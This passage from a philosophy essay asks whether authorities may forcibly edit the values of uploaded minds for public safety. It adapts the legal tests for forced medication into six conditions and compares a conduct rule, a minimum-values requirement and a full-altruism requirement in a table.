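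Shaw concedes that a drug which gave an offender roughly the preferences of a typical law-abiding person need not make him less free. She objects mainly that it is disrespectful to pin a man down and treat his moral motivation as so defective that it needs re-engineering. She also cites research in which most psychiatric patients who had been forcibly controlled in some way preferred seclusion or physical restraint to forced medication.

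Other critics question the comparison. In *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?* (2016), Barn points out that Douglas must show both that imprisonment without consent is justified and that forced medical treatment isn't relevantly different. Kirchmair (2019) thinks a human right to mental integrity and self-determination should come first, although the right is still weak. Douglas answered Shaw and Barn in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity* (2016), and *Neurointerventions and Informed Consent* agrees with him that principled defences of the consent requirement face considerable challenges.

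### Why uploads are not like offenders

Douglas's argument depends on the offender having done something to make himself liable. Uploads under a universal mandate have done nothing wrong, so even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't justify editing them. The University of Oxford research project *Ethics of Behavioural Influence and Prediction* plans to examine whether states may use such treatments on people who have never offended but seem likely to. Even those people would have attracted suspicion as individuals, whereas a universal mandate singles people out because they run on computers.

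Jill and Jane are innocent too, so wrongdoing isn't the only possible ground for compulsion. But a doctor can test each of them for the virus. If only a hundred uploads in a million are dangerous and nobody can tell which, a mandate would impose Friendliness on 999,900 harmless ones. Governments confined whole populations to their homes in 2020 for a similar reason, but they restricted people's actions rather than their values, and only temporarily.

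The comparison with medicine also fails because a selfish upload isn't ill. Forced medication has to be in the patient's medical interest, but the purpose of this edit is to protect other people. The authority might owe her compensation for it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs whose makers restrict them for public safety may deserve compensation, perhaps once the danger has passed.

Joe is the better comparison for a powerful upload. Like him, she is dangerous through no fault of her own, and only while she has access to something she could live without. If the authorities should take away Joe's car before they inject him, they should take away the upload's fast hardware before they edit her.

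### Conditions for a defensible requirement

The courts' tests for forced medication can be adapted to people who are neither ill nor guilty. A requirement that binds uploads without their consent should meet six conditions.

- **Grave harm to others.** The requirement must prevent something like death, serious injury or the forced alteration of other minds. Unkindness isn't enough, and neither is the upload's own good.
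- **Proven effect.** There must be evidence from minds like hers that the measure works and doesn't create new dangers. The court in *Sell* wanted the drugs to be substantially likely to work, and a permanent edit should have to meet at least that standard.
- **No less intrusive means.** The authority must first consider limits on speed, copying and hardware.
- **Equal application.** A biological person with equal power must face an equal burden. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status whatever they are made of. They still allow different rules where the substrate gives people different abilities, such as copying, so the rule should depend on power. The American military, for example, checks the reliability of people who handle nuclear weapons and takes those who fail off the job. It doesn't rewrite their motives.
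- **Independent review.** Whoever wants the edit shouldn't have the last word on whether to make it, or the authority's power becomes what Pettit calls domination. Five decisions by doctors, officials and judges preceded the Supreme Court's ruling on Sell. For uploads, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector with published code, which could examine a private machine, report only whether a crime was under way, and then discard its memories of the visit.
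- **Reversibility.** The authority must be able to undo the measure if it was a mistake or the danger passes.

| Condition | Conduct rule | Minimum-values requirement | Full-altruism requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave harm to others | Met, if it covers only acts such as killing or altering people | Met only for uploads who could cause a catastrophe | Not met: most of what it forbids, such as spending on oneself, harms nobody |
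| Proven effect | Partly met: policing and computer security work against ordinary crime, but nobody has tried them on minds this powerful | Not met yet: nobody can edit an upload's values | Not met, and altruists may cause disasters with good intentions |
| No less intrusive means | Usually met, though inspection costs privacy | Met only if some attack would get past every guard and every limit on hardware | Not met: minimum values would protect others with far less change |
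| Equal application | Met: the same laws can bind everyone | Met if biological people with equal power must also accept the edit or give up the power | Unlikely: few biological people would accept it for themselves |
| Independent review | Met, if uploads can appeal against a refusal | Possible but difficult: reviewers must judge whether a value is stable | Not met: reviewers would have to weigh all her interests against everyone else's |
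| Reversibility | Mostly met: the authority can lift a ban, but can't give back lost time | Met if she can have the edit undone after giving up the power | Not met in practice: she may no longer want her old values, and what she gave away is gone |

Requiring uploaded minds to be fully altruistic would be unjustified even if the technology for editing values were proven to work. Better editing would meet the condition that the change be effective, but not the condition that it prevent grave harm, because spending money on oneself is not a grave harm.

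The minimum-values requirement has the most conditional verdicts. Nobody could justify imposing it today, because nobody could show that it works. Gathering the evidence would mean testing edits on people, so the authority would need volunteers.

Applying the same rule to humans with similar power also tests whether the authority is sincere. A president who can order a nuclear strike has about as much power to kill as the uploads in the safety argument, yet no country requires its president to take a drug to increase empathy before taking office. Legislators who would reject such a law for presidents should explain why uploads are different. They could fairly answer that generals, courts and voters constrain a president, but that is also a reason to place similar checks on uploads before editing them.

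Reversibility seems to conflict with safety, since an upload who could remove her respect for rights at will might remove it just before an attack. Requiring her to give up her powers first can prevent this. She would hand back the fast hardware and the ability to copy herself, an independent reviewer would confirm that she had kept nothing hidden, and only then could she restore her old values. The authority would have to include any copies she had made in this process, because one of them might have kept the powers she was giving up.
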